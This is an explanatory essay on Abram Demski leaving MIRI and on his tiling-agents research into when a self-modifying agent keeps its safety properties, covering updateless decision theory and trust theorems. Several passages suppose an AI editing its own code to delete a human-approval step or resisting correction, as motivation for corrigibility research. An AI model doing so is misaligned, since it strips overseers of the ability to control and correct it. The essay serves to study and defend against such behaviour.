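# Abram Demski's "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" and the case for theoretical alignment research

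## Why MIRI ended its agent foundations team

*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* is a short post that Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published on 8 August 2024 on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had changed its strategy and eliminated its agent foundations team, which included Demski. He had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he had then applied for grants and looked for work. Nobody had yet agreed to fund him, so he asked readers to pay for the research directly through Patreon, a subscription site.

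Demski planned to keep working on the same subject. Several people at MIRI, and some outside it, had told him he would do better to carry on roughly as before. So MIRI ended the team even though some people there still wanted at least part of its work to continue.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. Developers can make a lot of progress on aligning a chatbot by trial and error. MIRI is concerned with systems far more intelligent than people, where one serious error might leave nobody able to correct it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, and it aims to make aligning these more intelligent systems tractable.

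Two papers illustrate the team's work. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Demski and his teammate Scott Garrabrant, sets out the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and can be changed by it. Textbook decision theory instead assumes an agent that stands outside its world and has unlimited time to calculate. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four co-authors, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. No efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

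### MIRI's priorities from 2000 to 2023

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, describes several changes of course. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who would take the risks of such AI seriously. In 2013 it made agent foundations its focus.

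That lasted about four years. Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI focused mainly on new alignment projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. It kept supporting the agent foundations team at a smaller scale, but the team stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it.

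By 2024, agent foundations had not been MIRI's main focus for seven years. The team had lasted longer than the programme that displaced it, but MIRI maintained the team's work without trying to expand it.

### The case for policy first

According to Bourgon's update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution because it thought an international halt to AI development would be so hard to achieve. It changed its mind as it became less hopeful about a timely technical solution and more hopeful about persuasion.

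OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it more plausible to them that developers could build world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how far away they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, meaning roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

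The public reaction gave MIRI hope that persuasion could work. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and non-specialists responded more reasonably than MIRI had expected. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a United States Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

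MIRI therefore adopted a new first objective, an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut a dangerous project down later. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* stated the aim more bluntly, as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the first MIRI newsletter since July 2022, Harlan Stewart (2024) described a halt long enough for the world to find a realistic path forward.

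Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. The argument therefore depends on how likely one thinks each plan is to succeed.

MIRI's two most prominent thinkers had somewhat different reasons for seeing so little hope in alignment research. In an exchange that readers discussed under the LessWrong copy of the update, Yudkowsky no longer believed that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment even with thirty to fifty years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. Soares, whom a MIRI staff member quoted in the same discussion, thought the technical problem was comparable to others that science has mastered. He was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he did not expect most people to see the need until too late. Yet Bourgon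 reported that both men thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human cognition first, for example by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter humans.

That last view bears directly on the team's fate. If it is right, more time for the existing researchers would not have been enough.

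Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, dissented from the new order of priorities in a footnote to the update. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term, and wanted the organisation to use its agent foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

One LessWrong commenter disputed the premise, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. This is a fair point about the evidence, because slow progress by such a small and similar group could mean either that the problem is beyond reach or that few people have tried, and MIRI's own record is not enough to tell which.

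### The June 2024 newsletter

MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter*, which Harlan Stewart posted to LessWrong on 14 June, that it would part ways with the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", at the end of the month. The team's members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. MIRI explained that, as AI capabilities advanced, the two had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and had moved on to other priorities. MIRI also praised the team's "stellar work" on one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces.

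Senior leadership had considered at least two alternatives. One was to give the team a new focus. Another was to make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity lends a project its legal status and handles its money. The group would have had restricted funding, or money reserved for its own use, as the forecasting group AI Impacts did. MIRI wrote only that parting ways "made the most sense" and gave no detailed reason for rejecting either alternative.

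Lack of money is a poor explanation for the decision. In *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, which Alex Vermeer wrote that December, MIRI projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and 2024 spending of $5.6 million, less than planned. It had dropped a planned fundraiser because it did not urgently need one. Vermeer wrote that MIRI changed its wider strategy because it had concluded that alignment research, both its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The sponsorship option also counts against a financial explanation, since restricted funding would have limited the team's claim on MIRI's general budget. MIRI turned down some continuing responsibility for the work as well as the cost.

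### What is a pause for?

A LessWrong commenter on the newsletter was surprised that MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems it thinks humanity has to solve, since a pause is valuable because somebody uses the extra time. The commenter understood why an organisation campaigning for a pause would restructure a research team that no longer fitted. The commenter also anticipated the answer about enhanced humans, arguing that even if the plan is to pause and raise a more intelligent generation, that generation should inherit as much earlier work as possible. Finally, the commenter asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would support themselves.

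Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications staff, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope" in this line of research to keep backing it. Bensinger personally thought it was net-positive that the research existed. As Bensinger understood it, MIRI was open to any work that looked promising and either suited MIRI or was unlikely to happen elsewhere, whether or not it was alignment work and whether or not it needed a pause to pay off. Another reader asked what alignment work would meet that standard, and whether MIRI was setting an unusually high bar for it.

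Bensinger's reply is more informative than the newsletter because it does not rest on timing. Shortage of time is an odd reason for an organisation in MIRI's position to give up theoretical research. If governments agree to a halt, researchers gain time. Bensinger wrote in another discussion that a well-designed halt might, with luck, give researchers "quite a few decades", and he supported human enhancement and, plausibly, alignment work alongside it. Without a halt, MIRI expects a catastrophe that its other work would be very unlikely to avert either. So the shortage of time counts against agent foundations mostly in futures where MIRI has little hope for any of its work. To justify closing the team, MIRI would also have to argue that this line of research is unpromising even with time, that unenhanced people cannot do it, or that a campaigning organisation is the wrong place for it. Bensinger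 gave the first of these as leadership's view, in summary and without an argument.

Someone else in the thread made the same complaint, arguing that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. By that measure, a year's delay in which nobody learns anything useful is worth nothing. The formula suits a short pause best. MIRI was asking for a nearly complete and indefinite halt, which would leave time to rebuild a research field from a low base, although the people who know the old work might have left by then.

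### A home of its own

The most detailed comment on the closure came from someone who at first thought it was a really bad move. This commenter drafted but never published an open letter against it, arguing that the research might be critical and that a team should be ready in case AI systems could speed it up for a while before the danger arrived. After more talks with the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be healthier in an institution devoted to agent foundations, where they could raise their own money and set their own agendas, than "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work".

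By then the commenter had spent a few weeks helping the team find a fiscal sponsor and advising them on how to form an organisation. This looked likely to work for most of the individuals, but the team had not settled on a leader or a common agenda, and the short-term result would probably be an umbrella body hosting separate researchers. A second commenter thought this was the right place to start and saw no need to force a shared agenda. A third thought the separation would benefit both sides, since MIRI could take more controversial positions without tying the researchers to them, and the researchers could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

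These arguments support a separation even if MIRI was wrong about the research, but they explain the timing less well. In June the team had two weeks left at MIRI and no new home arranged, and in August Demski still had no funding.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, still praised the agent foundations team during MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, writing that it "was a slam dunk at the time" but stressing that this was a personal opinion and not MIRI's position. Sabien thought the team had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in the wider AI field. A later research push, in 2020 and 2021, was in Sabien's view the right bet but produced essentially nothing. Sabien gave no specific examples to support the praise for the team, and influence on how people think about agents is a lower bar than the one Soares and Yudkowsky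 applied in 2024, because a team can have that influence and still work too slowly to make a dangerous system safe.

In late 2026, MIRI is still following the strategy it set in 2024, trying to persuade the public and governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. *The Problem*, its standing account of its position, gives its research scientists' view that such AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by giving away a thousand electronic copies.

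## Demski's research plan: when one agent can trust another

Demski took the advice to carry on roughly as before. His first priority in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* was the tiling agents programme, which MIRI had begun more than a decade earlier. Its aim is to work out when an agent that can rewrite itself will choose to keep the properties that make it safe. He also planned to continue with deconfusion, which means making a vague concept clear enough to reason about precisely. He thought that confusion about concepts such as human values was still the bottleneck to progress in AI safety. He was interested, too, in using current AI to speed up safety research.

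The post covers this in only a few sentences. Demski gave a fuller account that November in *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description for a volunteer research programme. The first theorems appeared in *Understanding Trust* (2025), which he wrote with two of the programme's participants, Hsia and Rapoport.

### Trust and tiling

Suppose an AI system asks for human approval before it does anything drastic, but can also edit its own code. If it would reach its goals more easily without the approval step, it has a reason to delete that step. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them over time. The name comes from the way a tiling repeats a shape across a plane.

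Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust. They divide an agent's life into moments, each containing a single decision. One moment trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, the first does not prefer to. A set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier moments trust its later ones. Any such claim holds only for a given list of possible modifications, since an agent might not want to change its goals but still want to change how it forms beliefs. A safety property will rarely tile by itself, because the argument that it persists relies on other facts about the agent, such as how it chooses actions, and those facts have to persist too. Demski and colleagues therefore study whole agent designs.

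Trust in this sense depends only on the first agent's beliefs and preferences. An agent with a harmful goal can trust its later self completely, in which case the harmful goal tiles. A tiling theorem can therefore show that a good property will last, but someone must first build that property into the agent.

A reader of Demski's post asked whether tiling amounted to high-fidelity copying. Demski replied that it mostly did, but that an AI might preserve what matters for safety and radically change everything else. He also disliked the suggestion that an outside system makes the copies. He thinks the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself. Nobody can predict such a thing in detail, so one has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals.

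In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski objected to the idea of avoiding the whole problem by building AI that cannot rewrite itself. If a system would drop its safety constraints given the chance, he argued, its developers are effectively in a fight with it, because they must deny it every chance. A commenter there proposed studying systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest grows more capable, which might make proofs easier. Demski was more pessimistic, because if people do not understand the algorithm, they cannot rule out that training produces agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement.

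### Four reasons to study it

Demski's post gives two motivations. The first is to find conditions under which AI systems will want to preserve their safety properties. The second is to understand when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Demski and colleagues treat this as a version of the alignment problem. They ask whether people who built AI according to some proposal would have cause to wish they had built it differently.

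*Seeking Collaborators* adds a case with the roles reversed, where an AI system could modify people, for instance by manipulating them. An AI that trusts people in the technical sense would not choose to do so. Demski uses this as a model of corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct, modify or shut it down. When someone tries to change the system, it should neither prevent nor encourage the change.

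The remaining motivation is to test theories of rational choice. If a decision theory recommends replacing itself with a different one, it is flawed by its own standards. Causal decision theory, which recommends the action that causes the best results, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. After the prediction, taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one, so the theory recommends taking both. Before the prediction, it recommends becoming someone who takes only the closed box. Demski values the test because it eliminates most existing decision theories.

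### Why the proof-based approach stalled

MIRI first studied tiling with agents that act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote the founding paper, and Yudkowsky posted a draft to LessWrong in June 2013 under the title *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Proof appealed to him because small risks accumulate. If each self-modification has an independent 1% chance of causing disaster, the chance of disaster over a hundred of them is about 63%. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step.

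Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor with the same rule and proof system. The agent can easily verify that the successor will act only on proofs of safety. But to approve the successor, the agent must also conclude that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem blocks that step. It states that if a sufficiently strong proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, it is true", then the system can already prove the statement. Suppose the system could prove this conditional for every statement, including "0 equals 1". By the theorem, it would then prove that 0 equals 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all statements it proves are true, and the parent cannot in general trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

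The parent could give the successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But then each generation can prove less than the last, until one can't approve any successor. The parent could instead check every action the successor might take. This violates the principle that an agent must be able to trust another without predicting its actions in detail, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A parent that has to work out all its successor's decisions beforehand gains little from building a smarter one.

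Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but these had odd side effects. One workaround leaves the agent believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction. They described the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed, and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. One commenter thought there were so many possible models of future AI that work on this one would probably prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formal attempt, even a wrong one, lets researchers say exactly what they cannot yet do. Demski later took up the open problem about probabilities, which partly supports Yudkowsky's answer, but it took more than a decade to get from that problem to *Understanding Trust*.

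Some researchers still pursue the proof-based approach. In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) has the agent prove that whenever a new successor comes along, a proof of that successor's safety will exist at that time, instead of proving now that every future successor is safe. In Payor's toy example, this is enough for the agent to accept itself as a successor.

Demski had lost interest in proof-based tiling by late 2024. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof requires a system to be certain about what it has established, and fails if the system can be even slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Armstrong's observation removed the obstacle but did not supply a tiling theorem. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that probabilistic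 results looked strong enough and required solutions that looked less suspicious. He also thought that maximising expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, described agents better than searching for a proof that each action was safe.

Using probability added a difficulty, because logicians had good tools for systems that refer to themselves and probability theorists did not. In research for MIRI, Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein supplied such a tool with reflective oracles, imaginary machines on which a program can look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. Demski did not want to build on these. An agent that can foresee everything another will do has no trouble trusting it, but the Vingean principle rules out such foresight.

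### Updateless decision theory

The new theorems concern agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). A thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows what the theory is for. In *Understanding Trust*'s version, Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads.

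Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. Causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory, both imply that you should refuse. (Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome.) Before the flip, though, a commitment to pay was worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), while refusing was worth nothing. So an agent that would refuse has a reason, before the flip, to turn itself into one that would pay, which means its way of making decisions does not tile.

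LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* adds two qualifications. A causal agent sees the value of committing only if it can do so before Omega examines it, since afterwards its decision can no longer affect the prediction. An agent of either kind may still pay if it suspects that it is the simulation Omega is running to make the prediction.

Wei Dai proposed what became UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Under this rule, an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it observed anything. Dai pictured the agent as a program choosing its own output. Omega's prediction depends on what the program would do, so by choosing to pay on heads, the agent also determines what Omega predicts on tails.

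A UDT agent still uses what it has learned unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues describe a variant in which Omega uses a biased coin and shows you some practice flips first. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular flips, you should estimate the bias from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you did see and pay, as you would with a fair coin.

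Its initial beliefs matter a great deal, however. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, that rewards exactly the people who would refuse Omega. Another calculated that if the reward is ten times the payment, as in *Understanding Trust*, paying is still the better policy when the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31%. UDT doesn't provide a way to set that probability.

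UDT also recommends carrying out some threats. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her, and he steals anyway. Retaliating now only leaves her worse off, but being known to retaliate may have been worthwhile overall, and if so, UDT recommends that she follow through. A decision theory can therefore pass the tiling test and still recommend conduct that few people would want from a powerful machine.

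Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time:

$$\pi^*(o) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in A_o} \; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $A_o$ is the set of actions available after it, and $u$ is utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The agent's policy, $\pi^*$, assigns an action to every possible observation. Under this formula, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, supposing that it responds to $o$ with $a$. The agent calculates that expectation with $p$, its beliefs before observing anything.

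Dai noticed in 2010 that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. *Understanding Trust* illustrates this with an agent that must press a red or a green button. Its memory of the choice is then wiped, and it chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the other choice being green, and suppose its present choice does not affect that estimate. Green is then worth $10q$ dollars and red $5(1-q)$, so red is worth more whenever $q$ is below one third. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red, and can end up with $5 when it could have had $10.

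UDT 1.1 repairs this by choosing the whole policy at once, from the set $\Pi$ of all possible policies:

$$\pi^* := \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

Pressing green both times is the best policy in the button game, so a UDT 1.1 agent adopts it.

### Three theorems

To prove anything about self-modification, Demski and colleagues needed to compare an agent that rewrites itself with one that does not. They pair every self-modifying action with a pretence that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also wave the iron about and change nothing. They then turn a policy that includes self-modifications into an "effective policy" by replacing each modification with its pretence and adding to the policy the behaviour that the modification would have forced. The effective policy produces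 the same outward behaviour with no rewiring.

The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its effective policy. A fair world can punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could walk somewhere else, but not for being written in a particular programming language. Any tiling theorem needs some assumption like this, because it would fail in a world that simply punished agents for staying the same.

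Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof is short. Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that behaves identically without self-modification, so by Policy Fairness the two have equal expected utility. No self-modifying policy can therefore be strictly best. The agent has no motive to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent between doing so and not.

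Demski and his co-authors did not find this very satisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent decides everything it will ever do in one enormous calculation, so no part of it has to trust another part whose decisions it can't predict. No one could build a powerful agent that way. UDT 1.0 looks more promising by the Vingean principle because it considers each choice separately, while uncertain about the others.

Theorem 2 states that a UDT 1.0 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and a further assumption, Policy Coordination. Under Policy Coordination, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged individually, is at least as good as the action the agent would take in that situation. The button game violates this assumption. Always pressing green is the better policy, but an agent that expects its other choice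 to be red judges a single press of green to be worse.

Suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is exactly as good overall as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that only pretending to self-modify in that situation, as the effective policy does, is at least as good as actually self-modifying, which contradicts the strict preference.

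Policy Coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion. In a fair world, an agent of this kind would want to rewrite itself because its separate choices might add up to a worse outcome than it could have had, and Policy Coordination rules out that case. According to the paper, the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that it believes its own decisions are good.

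In Theorem 3, the agent has to reason about how it makes decisions. Suppose it could force itself this morning to take a particular action this evening. Doing so could achieve no more than the best combination of a morning and an evening action. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the evening, and it expects that procedure to find the evening half of the best combination, so it loses nothing by waiting until evening to choose. It never needs to know what that choice will be, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle, unlike Theorem 1.

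This requires five assumptions and still depends on coordination. The agent must be certain that the evening action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of actions, and the button game can violate this condition too. The agent does have a better reason for trust, which now rests partly on its knowledge of its own decision rule.

Each self-modification in Theorem 3 may change the agent's response to exactly one observation, and may not trigger further modifications. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call these limits obviously severe. They expect to relax them considerably, but not entirely, because an agent that learns from experience can never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The paper also assumes that self-modifications always work as intended. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) reports that a follow-up paper drops this assumption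 and treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning.

A more damaging criticism is that Theorem 3 requires the agent to know, or else overestimate, how good its future action will be, though it need not know which action it will choose. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A real player might be confident of finding a decent move but have only a rough idea of its value. The paper concedes that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, and attributes the problem to computational uncertainty, the kind that more thinking alone could remove.

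All three theorems are about an agent trusting itself, but Demski's larger aim is for people to be able to trust AI. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that he could imagine solving the problem of computational uncertainty without learning much about that aim, because the results would mainly cover AI systems with precisely specified values. He therefore planned to extend the theory to agents serving people who are unsure of their own values, then to people who disagree with one another or think in different concepts, and eventually to many powerful AI systems that have to cooperate. He suspected that the first extension would offer a clear solution to corrigibility, though he had not worked it out formally.

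MATS's *Abram Demski*, a research training programme's page describing his work for applicants, reports that he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He models human scientific progress and AI progress as two separate reasoners, each with limited computing power, and asks when the first should trust the second.

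## Whether the research can be useful in time

MIRI and Demski agree that progress has been slow. MIRI thought the alignment field was very unlikely to succeed in time, and gave up this line of work. Demski accepted much of that premise but continued the research. In a grant proposal he wrote in late 2024 and later posted on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, he called slow progress the research's biggest problem. Many people expect superintelligence within a few years, and he found it plausible that work on tiling would not be done by then. Such abstract research, he wrote, often takes decades to reach concrete applications.

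Demski replied that tiling research was neglected, so more people could make a big difference, especially very talented ones. Everyone else he knew of who had worked on it had moved on, and he suspected that short timelines were part of the reason. He added that AI might soon be good enough to speed up the work, but conceded that this might also come too late.

Because few people work on theoretical alignment, one more researcher would add a lot to the field, but the field might still not finish in time. Its neglect is a better argument for paying one person to continue than for making the subject an institute's main focus, so Demski and MIRI could agree about the odds of finishing in time and still choose differently.

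The results would also have to reach the people who build AI. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski hoped for safety criteria and designs that researchers could broadly agree on and that would be used in commercial AI, perhaps through regulation. He thought tiling theory was still far from giving developers any non-obvious advice.

Researchers could save time by developing a theory only for systems with a fixed learning algorithm, leaving out AI that redesigns its own way of learning. The commenter who wanted to study such systems thought that current deep learning already fits the description, since the training procedure stays the same while the network grows more capable. Demski worried about inner agents with their own views on self-improvement, and asked how anyone would become confident that a system's learning algorithm would stay fixed. It also wouldn't be enough to prove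 where training eventually ends up, because any interesting system would take too long to get there.

The commenter answered that good guarantees for the whole system would also show that its parts were too limited to start improving themselves. But the commenter doubted that people could work out how to set up such training within two decades, so this route might not save much time.

### Uncertainty that more thinking would remove

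The main unsolved step in Demski's theory concerns agents that cannot think through all the consequences of their beliefs. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may not know whether a particular 300-digit number is prime. This is computational uncertainty, which more calculation can remove without any experiment or observation. It matters for trust because people rely on a chess program to win without being able to work out its moves.

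Ordinary probability theory leaves out this kind of doubt. Its usual defence is the Dutch book argument, which shows that if your probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that you will accept and that is certain to lose you money. Demski and colleagues point out that the argument assumes the bookmaker knows only what you know, plus every logical consequence of your beliefs. A bookmaker who has factored the 300-digit number can take your money even if you reasoned well in the time you had.

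Logical induction, MIRI's 2016 framework, therefore requires only that the probabilities be hard to exploit. They are like prices in a market where every trader is a reasonably fast computer program. Suppose a simple program can list statements that all turn out to be provable. If their prices stayed well below 1, a trader could keep buying them and collect 1 for each when its proof arrived. The prices therefore have to rise towards 1, often long before anyone finds the proofs.

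This guarantee applies in the long run and allows any finite number of early mistakes. A logical inductor's initial beliefs can therefore be almost anything, which is a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT) because it relies on the agent's initial beliefs.

Suppose Omega, the perfect predictor from the earlier thought experiment, replaces its coin with the trillionth binary digit of pi, with 0 counting as heads and 1 as tails. At even odds, a commitment to pay $10 on heads in order to receive $100 on tails has an expected value of $45, as before. But a new logical inductor might start out 95% confident in 0 for no good reason, which would make the commitment's expected value -$4.50. UDT would hold the agent to that first guess no matter how much it calculated afterwards.

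Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat the results of its own thinking the way UDT treats ordinary evidence, and use them unless it has a good reason not to. But UDT requires a list of possible observations, and it is unclear what the list should include when beliefs change through thought alone. They propose treating all the agent's current probabilities together as a single observation. A policy then assigns an action to every set of probabilities the agent might hold.

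To choose a policy, the agent has to estimate how likely it is to end up with each set. But at any moment, a logical inductor has given probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states all of those probabilities is far longer than any of these sentences.

Sam Eisenstat, another agent foundations researcher, suggested extra rules for these very long sentences. By one rule, if the agent supposes that it will hold certain probabilities tomorrow, then on that supposition it adopts them today. Another rule requires today's probability for any sentence $\phi$ to equal the average of the probabilities the agent might hold tomorrow:

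$$P_{n-1}(\phi) = \sum_{Q} P_{n-1}(Q_n = Q)\, Q[\phi]$$

Here $Q$ is a set of probabilities the agent might hold on day $n$, $Q[\phi]$ is the probability $Q$ gives to $\phi$, and $P_{n-1}(Q_n = Q)$ is the probability the agent gives, the day before, to holding $Q$. If an agent thinks it is equally likely to give a conjecture 90% or 30% tomorrow, it should give the conjecture 60% today. Under these rules, each change of mind works like learning an ordinary piece of evidence.

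The rules are still too weak. An agent can satisfy them by being certain that its beliefs will never change, so that every actual change is something it had considered impossible. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more constraints would be enough to make UDT 1.0 work, such as requiring the agent's estimates of two quantities to add up to its estimate of their sum. Even then, they expect the resulting theorems to be "woefully unrealistic". Demski and Martín Soto had already built a version of UDT for agents with computational uncertainty, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

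The Manifund proposal was more optimistic, since Demski wrote there that he believed he was close to a solution.

### The research after *Understanding Trust*

Demski wrote the follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, for the 2025 ILIAD conference on alignment theory. In it, any action may disrupt the agent's reasoning. A robot might damage its circuits, for example, just by walking through a puddle. Demski considered this an incremental improvement.

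*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) relaxes the assumption that an agent must know how good its future action will be before it knows what the action is. It shows that an agent that underestimates this value by at most $\varepsilon$ never prefers a self-modification by more than $\varepsilon$. For an agent that learns from the rewards it receives, the average error shrinks to zero over time.

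This is real progress on the step that Demski and colleagues had called almost a violation of the Vingean principle. But an average can shrink to zero even if the agent sometimes strongly wants to rewrite itself, and a single permanent rewrite might remove a safety property. The result also depends on an assumption about how the agent's choices relate to one another. Making the agent explore its environment is one way to reach the best outcome without that assumption, but this is an awkward requirement for a system whose mistakes may be irreversible.

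In November 2025, Demski turned to a different obstacle, the possibility that people and AI systems divide the world into different concepts. *Condensation* is his review of Eisenstat's theory of how to organise information. The review compares the problem to running an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to keep the pile small.

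Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take 50 pages to explain, and both rely on the same 30 pages about differential equations. If the shared material has its own notebook, the clerk needs 80 pages to answer a visitor who asks about one subject and 130 to answer a visitor who asks about both. If both subject notebooks repeat the shared pages, answering about both takes 160 pages. If one big notebook holds everything, answering about just one subject takes 130. The best arrangement therefore gives the shared idea its own notebook, and the theory treats such notebooks as a model of concepts. In *Condensation and Relevance* (January 2026), Demski calls the benefit local relevance, because answering a typical question takes only a small part of the stored information.

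Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same material approximately correspond to each other. If people and an AI system both organised what they know this well, each could translate the other's concepts, which would make it easier to say what it means for the system to share a human goal.

Demski also lists the theory's limits in the review. A nearly perfect arrangement does not always exist, and the theory counts the effort of fetching notebooks but lets the clerk spend any amount of effort reading them. It therefore ignores limits on computing power, which also make UDT so hard to finish. One commenter was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, saying that they tend to rely on questionable assumptions that make their theorems easy to misread, and to omit something vital such as the computation required. Demski had told the same commenter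 that the theorem was at least some evidence that different minds would represent a problem in similar ways.

By February 2026 Demski was trying to choose his next tiling theorem. In *Coherent Care* he wrote that he had many ideas but was struggling to narrow them down to an achievable step. In the same essay he carefully defends UDT against people who think it and its rivals answer different questions, UDT about which policy is best and the others about which action is best. He prefers to judge a decision theory by calculating how well it does in a given problem. He thinks this test is meaningful only if the beliefs given to the agent match how often things happen in that problem. On one natural way of making this condition precise, UDT gets the best average result in every problem that meets it.

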